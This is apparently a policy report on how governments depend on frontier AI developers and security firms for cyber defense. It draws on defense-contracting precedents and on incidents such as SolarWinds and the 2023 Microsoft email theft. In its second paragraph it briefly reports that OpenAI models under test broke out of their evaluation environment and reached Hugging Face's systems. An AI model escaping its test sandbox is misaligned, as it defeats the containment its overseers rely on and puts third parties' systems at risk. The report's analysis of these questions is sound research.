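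Specialist firms claim they can close some of that gap with better tools. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* reported in the summer that Aisle, an AI security company, had found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, while Mythos Preview had found one. Aisle combines commercial models with open ones that it has trained further. The comparison favors a company with a product to sell, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how long each system searched. Still, it shows that a determined team can find flaws that Mythos users had not reported.

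Combining models may help too. dualuse's *DeepSeek v4 thinks different* found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.1 tended to succeed on different problems and together matched Claude Opus 4.7 on ten simulated break-in tests. Defenders have also used open models in a real emergency. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself in July, when OpenAI models under test broke out of their evaluation environment and reached its systems.

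### When patching is the limit

Many practitioners think defenders have a larger problem than model quality. Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud, told Axios that a company without Mythos could still find an alarming number of flaws in its code with an ordinary GPT, Claude or Gemini model. Morgan Adamski of the consultancy PwC urged companies to concentrate on fundamentals such as access rules and a working patch program. According to Verizon figures cited in the Axios article, only about a quarter of attacks on companies with fewer than 1,000 employees involved exploiting a vulnerability, so a better tool for finding flaws would not have directly addressed the rest.

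The autumn's attacks support this view. In November the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September and that none of the weaknesses involved was new. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency attributed the lower cost of such attacks largely to hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

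Patching sets a ceiling on what a better model can achieve. In any month,

flaws fixed = the smaller of (flaws found, flaws the staff can fix)

Suppose the best model finds 100 real flaws a month in an agency's systems, the fallback finds 60, and the staff can fix 40. Losing the best model then doesn't change how many flaws the staff fix. If the agency doubles its repair capacity to 80, losing the best model means it fixes 20 fewer flaws a month. An agency that gets better at patching thus becomes more dependent on the best model.

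Some flaws are more serious than others, which the formula ignores. If the 40 flaws that only the best model can find include one that gives an intruder the whole network, losing that model matters even to a slow agency. The staff also need to know which 40 to fix first, and models don't judge that reliably. When AISI pointed a coding agent at its own source code, the agent produced many reports that it rated high or critical. An experienced engineer found that many of these flaws were less serious than rated or impossible to exploit, and this method, though the easiest to start, took the most staff time.

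CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, published in July, also treats slow repair as a central danger but reaches a different conclusion from Adamski. It recommends that organizations use frontier models where possible to find flaws and help write patches, because attackers will otherwise exploit flaws faster than people can fix them. It acknowledges that the strongest defensive results still come from pilots and controlled settings. Its recommendation would let staff fix more flaws, so the quality of the model would matter more.

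Automating the repairs is harder than automating the search. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, gave two reasons in a September post covered by Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's tool can check whether it has worked, while a defensive change often has no clear sign of success. Defenders also make these changes on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each action and be accountable for it. A newer model does not remove the need for that person, at least until researchers find ways to make automatic repairs safe, which Chismon called an unsolved problem.

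The companies and projects that make the software also find many of the flaws. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026) quotes NCSC chief Richard Horne as saying that big suppliers now fix hundreds of flaws in one update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. A council that runs standard software benefits from the best models by installing these updates, whether or not it has access to the models itself. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC urged IT teams to patch within hours. Moody's found that the median time to patch was 87 days even for flaws under active attack, so patching within hours would be a very large change, and it depends mostly on staff, testing and permission to switch systems off.

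### Which tasks need the best model

The evidence so far supports a rough rating, for each task, of how much an agency would lose by falling back on a model about six months old. The ratings for logs and patch ranking rest more on practitioners' judgment than on direct comparisons.

| Task | What mostly decides the result | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting logs and alerts | Good sensors, low cost, keeping data private | Small |
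| Ranking patches | Knowing which systems are exposed and what protects them | Small |
| Reviewing code for familiar kinds of flaw | Careful design and expert checking | Small to moderate |
| Finding new flaws in well-checked code, or dangerous combinations of flaws | Model skill and computing time | Large |
| Testing a network against the strongest attackers | Model skill | Very large |

Log triage means reading the records that computers keep of their own activity and picking out the few that suggest a break-in. There is so much text to read that price matters. At the rates implied by AISI's test runs, 10 billion tokens a month would cost about $8,500 with Opus 4.6 and $119 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Logs also reveal how a network is built, which is a reason to process them on the agency's own machines. A model can sort only what the sensors record. During AISI's exercise on its own cloud, a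 basic commercial alert system flagged none of the AI agents' activity, while a more advanced one caught some of it.

Ranking patches depends on facts that an outside model lacks until someone supplies them, such as whether a server faces the internet or whether another control already blocks the attack. In one of the British sessions, the AI lowered its rating of a flaw after finding a backup mechanism. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* judged GLM-5.2 best suited to this kind of sorting, internal analysis and code review under human supervision, and advised buyers not to treat it as a replacement for Mythos.

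A stronger model does help with ranking flaws in one respect. If it can turn a suspected flaw into a working attack in a safe test environment, the agency knows the flaw is dangerous and can stop arguing about its rating. Kimi K3 did not achieve full code execution on any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, which is a handicap for a defender using it for this purpose. This is the clearest case in which the difference between open and closed models affects defense as well as attack.

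Red teams lose the most from using an older model. A red team using GPT-5.6 Sol against a network like Zero Energy would probably have reported that the network withstood the attack, while the same team using GPT-6 Astra would have found a way in every time. The older model's result would have falsely reassured the network's owners, which may be worse than no test.

How much a defender needs the newest models depends on who is likely to attack it. A water company mainly faces criminals who use open models to exploit old weaknesses, and it can test itself with similar tools. An agency that guards military or intelligence networks must plan for attacks by other states, and CSIS notes that most assessments expect China either to have models with these abilities already or to develop them in just under a year. For that agency, a six-month-old fallback model may be good enough for routine scanning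 but not for its red team to imitate the attackers it most needs to stop.

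## What does defense contracting show about dependence on a few suppliers?

An agency whose red team needs the best model has only a few developers to choose from. The Pentagon has bought missiles and fighter aircraft from similarly few companies for decades, and government auditors have documented the resulting problems.

### One buyer and one seller

Economists call a market with one buyer and one seller a bilateral monopoly, and the market for fighter aircraft is close to one. The US government is the main customer and decides which other governments may buy, and once it has chosen a design, only one company can supply it. Such a market has no going rate, so the two sides negotiate a price between the least the seller will accept and the most the buyer will pay. Each side's bargaining position depends on what it would do if the talks failed.

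Buyers and suppliers often start out with alternatives and then lose them. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) illustrated this with a printing press in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*. An owner installs a press for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and the machine itself another $4,000, so the owner just breaks even. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is installed, the first publisher can claim financial trouble and push the price down toward $3,500, so the owner could lose up to $2,000 a day.

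The owner can also exploit the publisher. A newspaper that has to print tonight cannot wait for another press, so the owner can invent a breakdown and ask for more than $5,500. Either move is a hold-up. The threat works even if a contract forbids it, because the newspaper loses sales on the first day and a lawsuit takes much longer. Klein and colleagues noted that newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who plan further ahead and can use a printer anywhere in the country, generally do not. An agency can plan its weekly code scans ahead, much as a book publisher plans its printing, but during a live break-in it needs help immediately, as a newspaper needs its press.

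Fear of losing future business and long, enforceable contracts restrain both sides, but neither protects them completely. *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson's Nobel lecture (2009), argues that every complex contract is incomplete because its writers cannot foresee every disturbance. This matters little for generic assets, which can serve any customer. When assets are specific to one relationship, buyer and seller come to depend on each other, and the case for doing the work in-house grows stronger. Access to a general-purpose model is fairly generic, but the model's security clearance, its links to classified networks and the staff's knowledge of its false alarms are more specific.

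### A worked example of hold-up

Suppose an agency values its present supplier's service at 100 a year. A rival's service is worth 85 to the agency and costs 40, and switching costs 30 once. Over a single year, leaving would be worth 85 − 40 − 30 = 15 to the agency. It will therefore stay as long as its supplier's price leaves it at least 15, which means any price up to 85. Over a longer period the switching cost spreads out:

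highest price per year = (100 − 85) + 40 + (30 ÷ number of years)

| Situation | Highest price per year |
|---|---|
| No switching cost | 55 |
| Switching cost, one year | 85 |
| Switching cost, three years | 65 |
| Switching cost, ten years | 58 |

The first term is the supplier's advantage in quality, and the second is the rival's price. Only the third is hold-up, which totals 30 however long the period. The supplier can charge all of it at once if the agency cannot plan beyond this year's budget. Before the agency has connected to anyone, it would face set-up costs whichever supplier it chose, so the ceiling is 55, and signing a fixed price at that point keeps it there. Improving the rival's service from 85 to 95 also lowers every ceiling in the table by 10.

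The lowest price the supplier will accept depends on its other customers. Suppose serving the agency costs the supplier 20 a year. If nobody else wants the service, the supplier gains from any price above 20, and over one year the two sides can bargain between 20 and 85. If a bank would pay 70 for the same computing time, the supplier will not go below 70, and the range narrows to between 70 and 85.

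### From 51 contractors to five

The number of U.S. aerospace and defense prime contractors, the companies that contract directly with the government, fell from 51 to five in the 1990s, according to the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022). The remaining five were Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. The department took the figure from a 2002 commission on the aerospace industry. The department's count by weapon type shows a similar but uneven decline.

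| Weapon type | US suppliers, 1990 | US suppliers, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 2 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 4 |
| Helicopters | 4 | 3 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 1 |

The department also counted a drop in suppliers of expendable rockets from six to two. That count leaves out SpaceX, which reuses its boosters and was winning Pentagon launches by 2020, so new companies can sometimes enter the market.

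Mergers sped up when defense budgets fell. New programs are also rare, and a losing bidder may not be able to afford to keep its designers until the next one. The Defense Department said that studies had found no strong link between consolidation and higher program prices, but it was still worried about shortages and weaker incentives to innovate. Contracts with at least two bidders account for 50 to 60 percent of its spending, but only 15 to 40 percent of its spending on major weapons and equipment.

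Competition can also disappear within a single program, without any merger. IDA, a nonprofit research center that works for the Pentagon, describes a case in which companies compete only for the contract to develop a weapon. Years later, the government negotiates the price of each production batch with the winner, which earns more than a competitive market would allow. IDA stressed that neither side does anything improper. The outcome follows from the incentives. *Economic Incentives and the Defense Procurement Process* (Rogerson 1994) looks for such problems within the government as well as between the government and its suppliers. For example, the officers who want a weapon seldom have to find the money for it.

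### The F-35 and the data the government did not own

A government can buy an aircraft without getting the information needed to repair it. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) describes the American rules. The government has unlimited rights in technical data that it alone paid to develop, and narrower rights in data that a company developed with its own money. No matter who paid, the government also has unlimited rights in data needed for operation, maintenance, installation and training, except for detailed manufacturing or process data, which repairs often require.

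The F-35 fighter, built by Lockheed Martin, shows the consequences of depending on a few suppliers. Government staff must use contractors' computer systems to see the latest technical data, because the copies they receive are often out of date. Maintainers need contractors to repair some serious corrosion, and there are too few contractors to keep up. GAO recommended a strategy for intellectual property in 2014, but the program did not release one until July 2025.

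Lockheed Martin disputes part of this account. In reply to an earlier GAO study, the company said the government has unlimited access to all the aircraft's operation and maintenance data, according to NTD's *F-35 Stealth Fighter Only Mission Capable About Half the Time*. Both accounts can be true, because a repair may depend on manufacturing data that the law excludes from this category. In 2023 GAO recommended that the Pentagon reassess whether the government or the contractor should run the aircraft's information systems, and what data the military would then need to buy.

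GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the share of time an F-35 could fly at least one of its missions fell from 67 percent in fiscal 2021 to 44 percent in fiscal 2025. A lack of spare parts contributed, so missing data can explain only part of the decline. The Pentagon's recovery plan costs $13.7 billion more through 2031 than it had previously budgeted, and relies on private companies to deliver over $7 billion in parts and materials. In November 2026, GAO's *F-35 Program* called for closer oversight of the program's 26 million parts, worth about $31 billion.

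The Army's Stryker armored vehicle shows that a government can get better terms while companies are still competing for a contract. The Army tried and failed to buy unlimited rights to the data for the basic vehicle, and in 2024 it signed a five-year support contract for about $534 million with the only possible supplier. When several companies were competing to supply a new gun system for the vehicle, the Army told them that offering more data rights would count in their favor, and it got a complete set of technical data.

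### TransDigm's spare parts

TransDigm buys companies that make specialized aircraft parts, often ones that nobody else makes, and sets prices by what customers will pay. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Review of Parts Purchased From TransDigm Group, Inc* (2019) examined 47 of these parts and treated a profit of up to 15 percent of cost as reasonable. TransDigm earned more than that on 46 of them, with profits between 17 and 4,451 percent. The excess came to $16.1 million on sales of $26.2 million, so the government paid more than two and a half times what the auditors considered reasonable.

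Contracting officers asked TransDigm for cost data on 16 contracts, and it refused for 15 of them. At least five officers said the need was so urgent that they had to pay the price TransDigm asked.

A second audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Business Model for TransDigm Group Inc* (2021), found that TransDigm earned at least $20.8 million in excess profit on 150 contracts from January 2017 to June 2019. US law requires companies to certify their costs only on contracts above a threshold, which rose from $750,000 to $2 million in July 2018. More than 95 percent of the Pentagon's contracts with TransDigm fell below it.

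TransDigm rejected the findings. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Pentagon Seeks Refunds as Pressure Piles on Spare Parts Maker TransDigm*, the company said that auditors should measure profit against revenue, as businesses do, and not against cost. On that basis, the range in the first audit becomes roughly 15 to 98 percent, which is still very high at the top. The company also said that the auditors had counted real business costs as profit. This objection is more serious because it could reduce the total, but those costs would have to be very large to explain the prices of the most expensive parts.

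TransDigm refunded the $16.1 million after a congressional hearing. As of 2025 it had not refunded the $20.8 million, according to the Defense Logistics Agency (CBS News, *Congress scrutinized this CEO's company 6 years ago*). A Pentagon spokesperson had conceded that the department could not compel a voluntary refund (BNN Bloomberg, *Pentagon Contractor Accused of Overcharges Is Pursued by Lawmakers*).

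### What the government keeps

Even so, the government has powers over its suppliers that no newspaper has over a printer, including the power to audit them. The inspector general obtained cost data for 152 of the 153 contracts in the second TransDigm review, including data that the company had refused to give contracting officers. The audit exposed the prices after the government had paid them. This helped with the next negotiation and with Congress but did not recover the money.

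Cost data before signing would be more useful, but the rules don't require it for commercial products, which have made up more than 88 percent of new Pentagon awards since 2011. A model that thousands of businesses already use would normally count as commercial, so its developer would not have to certify its costs. Cost figures would also be less help in judging the price of a model than the price of a valve, because training is a large expense that all of a model's users share, and there is no obvious way to decide how much of it one agency should pay.

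The government also licenses arms exports, so a contractor that quarrels with Washington puts its foreign sales at risk. This power also applies to frontier developers, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models showed. The Pentagon has broad rights to the designs of weapons whose development it paid for, but private investors paid to train the frontier models, and a government customer has no claim to the weights unless it negotiates one.

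### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept a contract that the president considers necessary for national defense and to fill it ahead of other orders. The act defines national defense to include protecting critical infrastructure, so it covers much more than weapons. In 2020 President Trump used it to order General Motors to make ventilators. The act also lets the government subsidize production and demand information from industry. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may not charge more for a priority order than for a comparable ordinary one, which directly limits hold-up. Congress let the government's power to seize property under the act lapse in 1953, and most of the act's remaining powers expire unless Congress renews them.

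The Defense Production Act's reach over software is unsettled. The act covers services as well as goods, and an order for a model that the developer already sells is easier to justify than an order to change one. The first kind of order would move an agency to the front of the queue when computing power is short. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive said the Pentagon had threatened to use the act to remove the company's limits on military use. A broad reading relies on the act's wording, which covers anyone the president finds capable of doing the work. A narrow reading relies on the Commerce Department's rules, which let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a customer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. A developer could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms, and that an order to retrain a model compels speech, which the US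 Constitution restricts.

Developers have a weaker argument that they do not supply unfiltered models now that they offer approved users versions with looser filters. An order for GPT-5.5-Cyber, for example, would be for an existing product.

In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden used the Defense Production Act's information-gathering authority to require developers to report on very large AI training runs. Critics argued that Congress had intended that authority for surveys of industrial capacity. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on the question.

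These powers help only the United States. A European ministry cannot use them on an American developer, and an American priority order could make the ministry wait longer.

### The five tests applied

| Test | F-35 data and TransDigm parts | Hosted frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | Aircraft cannot fly or get repairs without them | High for red teams, lower for routine scanning |
| Alternatives | Often none once the design is fixed | Rival frontier models, and open-weight models some months behind |
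| Time to switch | Years | Days to months, depending on preparation |
| Remote control | Delivered aircraft keep flying, but current data sit on contractors' systems | The developer or its host state can stop the service at once |
| Who learns first | The contractor, about its own product | The developer, about flaws in other companies' products too |

When a contractor refuses to supply parts, a fleet wears down over months, which gives the government time to find money, lawyers or spare parts. An AI developer can end a service in an afternoon. However, the agency may be able to replace the model within weeks, while the Navy cannot replace the maker of a submarine part at any reasonable price.

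### Where frontier developers differ

Most of a frontier developer's revenue comes from businesses and consumers. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. One such contract, at its maximum value, equals about 0.3 percent of the $65 billion that Anthropic later raised from investors. A developer in this position could sell its computing time to a bank instead of the government. TransDigm is the closest match among the older cases. Of the 19 TransDigm units in the second audit, 13 made about 10 percent or less of their sales directly to the Pentagon, although more of their parts reached it through aircraft makers. The company could refuse the Pentagon's requests for cost data without putting most of its business at risk.

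AI models also change within months, while the Pentagon expects to maintain F-35s until 2088. Rapid change limits hold-up, because a supplier that overcharges may soon face a better rival. It also makes ownership less valuable, because a copy of a model's weights would fall behind attackers' tools within a year or so, whereas a complete set of F-35 drawings would stay useful for decades.

AI developers did not build their models to a government specification, so a state cannot hand the design to a second manufacturer, as it can with a weapon whose data it owns. The developers have also built little that only the state can use, which gives the state less power to demand better terms once they have invested. A shipyard with a half-finished submarine has no other buyer, whereas a developer whose government contract collapses can sell the same model to a bank.

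A company with little government revenue may still have more to lose from exclusion than a weapons maker. The Pentagon cannot easily ban its only supplier of tracked combat vehicles, but it can ban one AI developer and buy from another, so that threat is more credible. A ban can also spread to private customers, since many hold federal contracts and may drop a supplier to protect those contracts. Anthropic's cloud distributors, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are all federal contractors. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk is the closest thing to a test. Investors valued the company at close to $1 trillion a few months later, so they evidently did not expect the designation to ruin it, though lawsuits over its scope were still under way. Exclusion also deprives the state of whatever the banned model did better than its rivals.

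## What does reliance on private threat intelligence and software firms show?

Unlike weapons makers, which build what the state orders, cybersecurity firms sometimes see an attack on the government before the government does. They guard thousands of customers' networks, investigate break-ins, and sell what they learn as threat intelligence, which is information about who is attacking, how they do it, and how to spot them. Frontier AI developers now learn about flaws and attackers in a similar way, so cybersecurity firms are their closest precedent.

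### Mandiant and APT1

In February 2013 Mandiant, an American firm that investigates computer break-ins, blamed years of industrial espionage on Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. *Mandiant Exposes APT1* (Mcwhorter, 2013) announced evidence linking the unit to a group the firm called APT1, and reported 141 victims since 2006. Mandiant also released 3,000 technical traces of the group so that anyone could search their own network for it.

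Lawfare's *Mandiant Report on "APT1"* quotes Mandiant's earlier, more cautious view that the Chinese government might have authorized such attacks but that nobody could determine how far it was involved. Mandiant changed its view because of evidence from hundreds of investigations, which no single victim could have assembled.

American intelligence already knew about the group. The Council on Foreign Relations' *PLA Unit 61398* lists Byzantine Candor among the group's other names, and this was the US government's code name, which had become public through leaked diplomatic cables. Officials could not easily publish what they knew without revealing how they knew it, but Mandiant's report let them discuss the matter openly. China called the report "groundless", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Massive cyberattacks from China?* In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five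 of the unit's officers, and in September 2015 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets to help its companies.

Mandiant profited too when FireEye, another security firm, bought it at the end of 2013 for about $1 billion. The government depended on Mandiant for publicity rather than for detection, and it could have made its own case in public with some harm to its sources.

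### FireEye and SolarWinds

A private firm, FireEye, discovered the 2020 SolarWinds compromise, which the government had not known about. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told Congress how the firm had found a break-in on its own network in late November 2020. An alert showed that a second phone had been registered to receive an employee's login codes, and the employee had not registered it. More than 100 staff investigated. When other leads ran out, they took apart Orion, a network monitoring program made by the Texas company SolarWinds, and found malicious code inside its official updates. FireEye told SolarWinds on December 12 and published ways to detect the code the next day.

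The attackers worked for Russia's foreign intelligence service and had been inside SolarWinds since as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022). They broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. At a hearing reported by The Washington Times (2021), Senator Mark Warner said that the government's multibillion-dollar security effort had missed the attack until FireEye reported it.

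Schneier's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* relays a Wired report that in late May 2020 the Justice Department noticed strange traffic from a server running a trial copy of Orion but did not understand its significance. According to Wired, the department asked Mandiant and SolarWinds for help, and they did not find the cause either. FireEye's later discovery of the compromise therefore depended partly on luck and on the attackers' decision to target a firm with unusually good investigators.

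FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, told the Senate in written answers that he knew of no law requiring security firms to share threat information unless the government compelled them (Mandia, 2021, *Questions for Kevin Mandia, Chief Executive Officer, FireEye, Inc*). His firm usually needed a client's consent to share such information. It shared intelligence with agencies that paid for a subscription, and it could choose to warn the government about a major incident.

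According to the same answers, FireEye released two free tools in 2019 that automated a way of stealing the keys behind cloud logins, a method the SolarWinds attackers later used. FireEye sent agencies no official notice because it classed the method as a technique, not a vulnerability. It did mention the method to a Microsoft employee, at conferences, and in an informal talk at Fort Meade, the Maryland base where the NSA has its headquarters. Whether the government received a formal warning therefore depended on how a private company classified the danger.

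In May 2021 President Biden ordered new reporting rules for federal contractors and created the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, to investigate major incidents. The order directed the board to start with SolarWinds, but the board never reviewed that attack. In 2022 Congress passed a law directing CISA to write rules requiring critical infrastructure operators to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

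### The theft from Microsoft's cloud

The board's third investigation concerned the theft of American officials' email in 2023. When someone logs in to email, Microsoft's servers issue a digital pass, called a token, and sign it with a secret key. A hacking group with ties to the Chinese government had obtained a key from 2016 and was using it to sign its own tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's code let it open government and business accounts too. The group read the mail of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

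The State Department was the first to notice the intrusion, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The department had bought an expensive license that included a log of every time a program opened a mailbox. Its staff had used the log to write their own alarm for unusual access, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, which went off in mid-June. Few if any other victims had the license. Even with it, an organization had to analyze the log closely, which few did and smaller ones would have struggled to do.

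The other victims had to rely on Microsoft. The company notified the Commerce Department on June 23, a week after the State Department had raised the alarm. Commerce then turned on the premium log but could not see earlier activity, because Microsoft had not collected that data for customers without the license. Britain's NCSC could not check Microsoft's account of earlier activity for the same reason. Acting on the company's first theory, the NCSC spent two days needlessly gathering victims' phones and other devices. The FBI obtained a list of affected accounts on July 10. Microsoft said that laws and contracts limited what it could share without the victims' consent.

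In September 2023, Microsoft announced that the attackers had probably found the key in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails. It soon realized that it had no evidence the key had ever been in such a file, but it did not correct the claim until March 2024, when the board was finishing its work. The company had called the errors in its announcement "not material". The board disagreed, because customers who thought Microsoft had found the cause could not judge their own risk. At the end of the review, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

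The board concluded that the break-in was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Other large cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. The board wanted all of these companies, including Microsoft, to provide basic security logs at no extra charge, which Microsoft had begun to do after the theft became public. In a reply published by Fortune (2024), Microsoft thanked the board and promised to keep strengthening its systems. Agencies kept using Microsoft's email, so the harm to the company was mainly to its reputation.

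### The end of the review board

On January 20, 2025, the acting homeland security secretary ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, including the board's, citing "misuse of resources", according to Cybersecurity Dive. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into nine American telecom companies. According to a letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), the removals had "significantly impacted" that work.

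Critics had reasonable complaints about the board. Government Executive's *Senators urge DHS to reinstate disbanded cyber review board* (2025) reports that a Republican lawmaker worried that members from industry might investigate their competitors. Dmitri Alperovitch, the board's deputy chair and a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, said some telecom companies had refused to share details of the Salt Typhoon break-ins with CISA because the board was part of the agency. He thought a new board would need the power to compel evidence. Microsoft had cooperated fully with the old board, but the board could not force other companies to do the same.

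The Department of Homeland Security promised to bring back the Cyber Safety Review Board "at the right time", but had not done so as of November 20, 2026, according to *Quo iisti CSRB?* (Rosenzweig, 2026). That month, Microsoft had an email outage of nearly a day, and there were failures at the aviation regulator, a large bank and the NSA. Rosenzweig noted growing suspicion that AI, or the rush to patch flaws that AI had found, caused these incidents. No independent public body exists to test that suspicion or the companies' own explanations.

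### One faulty update

A supplier can also do great harm by accident. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its security software, which runs in the core of Windows. The update supplied 21 pieces of data where the software expected 20, so the software tried to read memory it should not have and crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had already failed. Many would not restart until someone deleted a file by hand. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed treatment, and some American emergency call centers lost service.

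Customers had chosen CrowdStrike over rivals such as Microsoft, and most stayed. The company reported keeping 97 percent of its existing subscription revenue in the quarter that ended that October. Most customers thought that replacing security software on thousands of machines would cost more than the risk justified.

Using a second supplier makes a total outage less likely but a partial one more likely. Suppose each supplier has a 2 percent chance per year of a failure like this. An agency with one supplier has a 2 percent chance of losing every machine. If it moves half its machines to another product and the two fail independently, the chance of losing them all falls to 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 percent, while the chance of losing exactly half rises to about 3.9 percent. The average loss is the same, and the agency pays to run two systems, but in almost every year with a failure, half its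 machines keep working. The benefit shrinks if both products depend on the same cloud or operating system.

### When private defenders rely on the state

Companies depend on public services as well. The CVE numbers that identify known security flaws come from a catalog that MITRE, an American nonprofit, has run since 1999 with federal money. The catalog has grown from 321 entries to over 300,000 (Rijo 2026, *CVE*). Security products and patching teams around the world rely on it.

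On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned that its contract to run the CVE program, which catalogs software vulnerabilities, would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract by 11 months at the last minute. Some members of the program's board announced a foundation so that the catalog would not depend on a single government, and the European Union's cybersecurity agency opened its own database. Nobody seems to have been using the contract as a threat, but the scare did nearly as much damage as a deliberate threat would have.

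MITRE still runs the CVE Program and CISA still sponsors it, according to MITRE's *Contacting the CVE Program*. DiMolfetta's *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (2026) reported in June that lawmakers wanted to write CISA's role into the annual defense bill. Officials welcomed more stability for the program but warned against rules too rigid to adapt, according to DiMolfetta's *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026).

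CISA has since published plans to improve the catalog's data as the number of entries surges. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, found experts skeptical, partly because CISA had not released the figures needed to measure progress. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA's CVE program shake-up*, covered a new framework for the program in November. The catalog's users still depend on one agency's budget and depleted staff.

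### Ukraine's private defenders

Ukraine relied on foreign companies to protect its networks and data during Russia's 2022 invasion. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in *Defending Ukraine* (2022) that the company detected new data-destroying software hours before Russian troops crossed the border on February 24 and warned the Ukrainian government. A week earlier, Ukraine's parliament had lifted a ban on keeping government data in the public cloud. Microsoft helped ministries move their data to servers abroad, and Amazon sent suitcase-sized storage devices to carry records out of the country. According to Smith, one of Russia's early missile strikes hit a government data center, so moving the data probably saved records. In April, the Slovak security firm ESET helped Ukrainian officials stop an attack on the power grid.

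The companies paid for much of this support themselves. In November 2022 Microsoft put its total support for Ukraine at more than $400 million, including about $100 million promised for 2023. Britain's first government package for Ukrainian cyber defense was £6.35 million. The figures are not directly comparable, since Microsoft valued its services at its own prices, but no ministry had a ready substitute for a worldwide cloud.

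The firms could have withdrawn hosting, software licenses, engineers and warnings. Losing the hosting would have hurt most, because moving a government's records again during a war would take months. Withdrawal was technically easy, and Microsoft had suspended new sales in Russia within days of the invasion. But withdrawing from Ukraine would have outraged the companies' home governments and many customers, which made a threat to do so hard to believe. Ukraine also had several suppliers. Still, the help rested largely on goodwill, and a dispute that autumn over who would pay for satellite internet in Ukraine showed that this goodwill had limits.

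### Public work without public duties

Kristen Eichensehr, an American law professor, argued in *Public-Private Cybersecurity* (2017) that the United States had drifted into letting companies do much of the government's security work. Her examples were shutting down networks of infected computers, fixing previously unknown software flaws, naming foreign attackers, and defending private systems against other states. A government sets a contractor's tasks and duties by contract, but companies doing this work often choose their own tasks and have no contract to bind them. Eichensehr thought that companies frequently served the public well, and that the government could also endanger public values, for example by keeping flaws secret. But she thought company and public interests matched by luck and could diverge.

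*Public–Private Partnerships in National Cyber-Security Strategies* (2016), by the international relations scholar Madeline Carr, offers a reason for the drift. Governments made partnership the center of their strategies without settling who was responsible for what. Politicians were reluctant to claim authority over private networks, and companies accepted responsibility for security only as far as it made business sense. Microsoft's decision to charge for premium logs fits this account well. It was an ordinary business decision, and it left most of the victims in 2023 unable to see the theft.

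Florian Egloff's *Semi-State Actors in Cybersecurity* (2022) compares large technology companies to the trading companies of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, which worked with their home states but also dealt with foreign rulers on their own account. Microsoft told the review board that it normally contacts the Chinese government at a high level after incidents like the 2023 theft. The board was pleased to hear that the company had waited to do so until it had fixed the problem. The comparison fits Microsoft as a supplier that has business with both the victim and the suspected attacker, though Microsoft has no army and governs no territory.

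The main argument against these worries is that no single firm has had much power, because many firms compete. This is largely true in threat intelligence. If Mandiant had kept quiet about APT1, another firm could have published, since several were tracking the same group under other names. Competitors also check each other's claims. After Microsoft's first account of the 2023 theft, the cloud security company Wiz found that the stolen key could give access to many more kinds of application than Microsoft had reported.

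Competition helps much less where one company controls the system under attack. Wiz could work out what the key might have opened, but only Microsoft could identify most of the victims. Competition also does not create a duty to warn, as Mandia's answers to the Senate show. Mergers can weaken competition too. Google bought Mandiant in 2022, so one company now trains frontier models, runs a major cloud and investigates other companies' break-ins.

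### What carries over to AI developers

| Test | Threat intelligence firms | Cloud and security software suppliers | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | High when an attack spans many victims | Very high, since daily work stops without them | Lower for occasional scans, higher once security products rely on the model |
| Alternatives | Many firms, often tracking the same attackers | Rivals exist, but only the supplier can see inside its systems | Few rivals, and only the developer sees most use of its hosted models |
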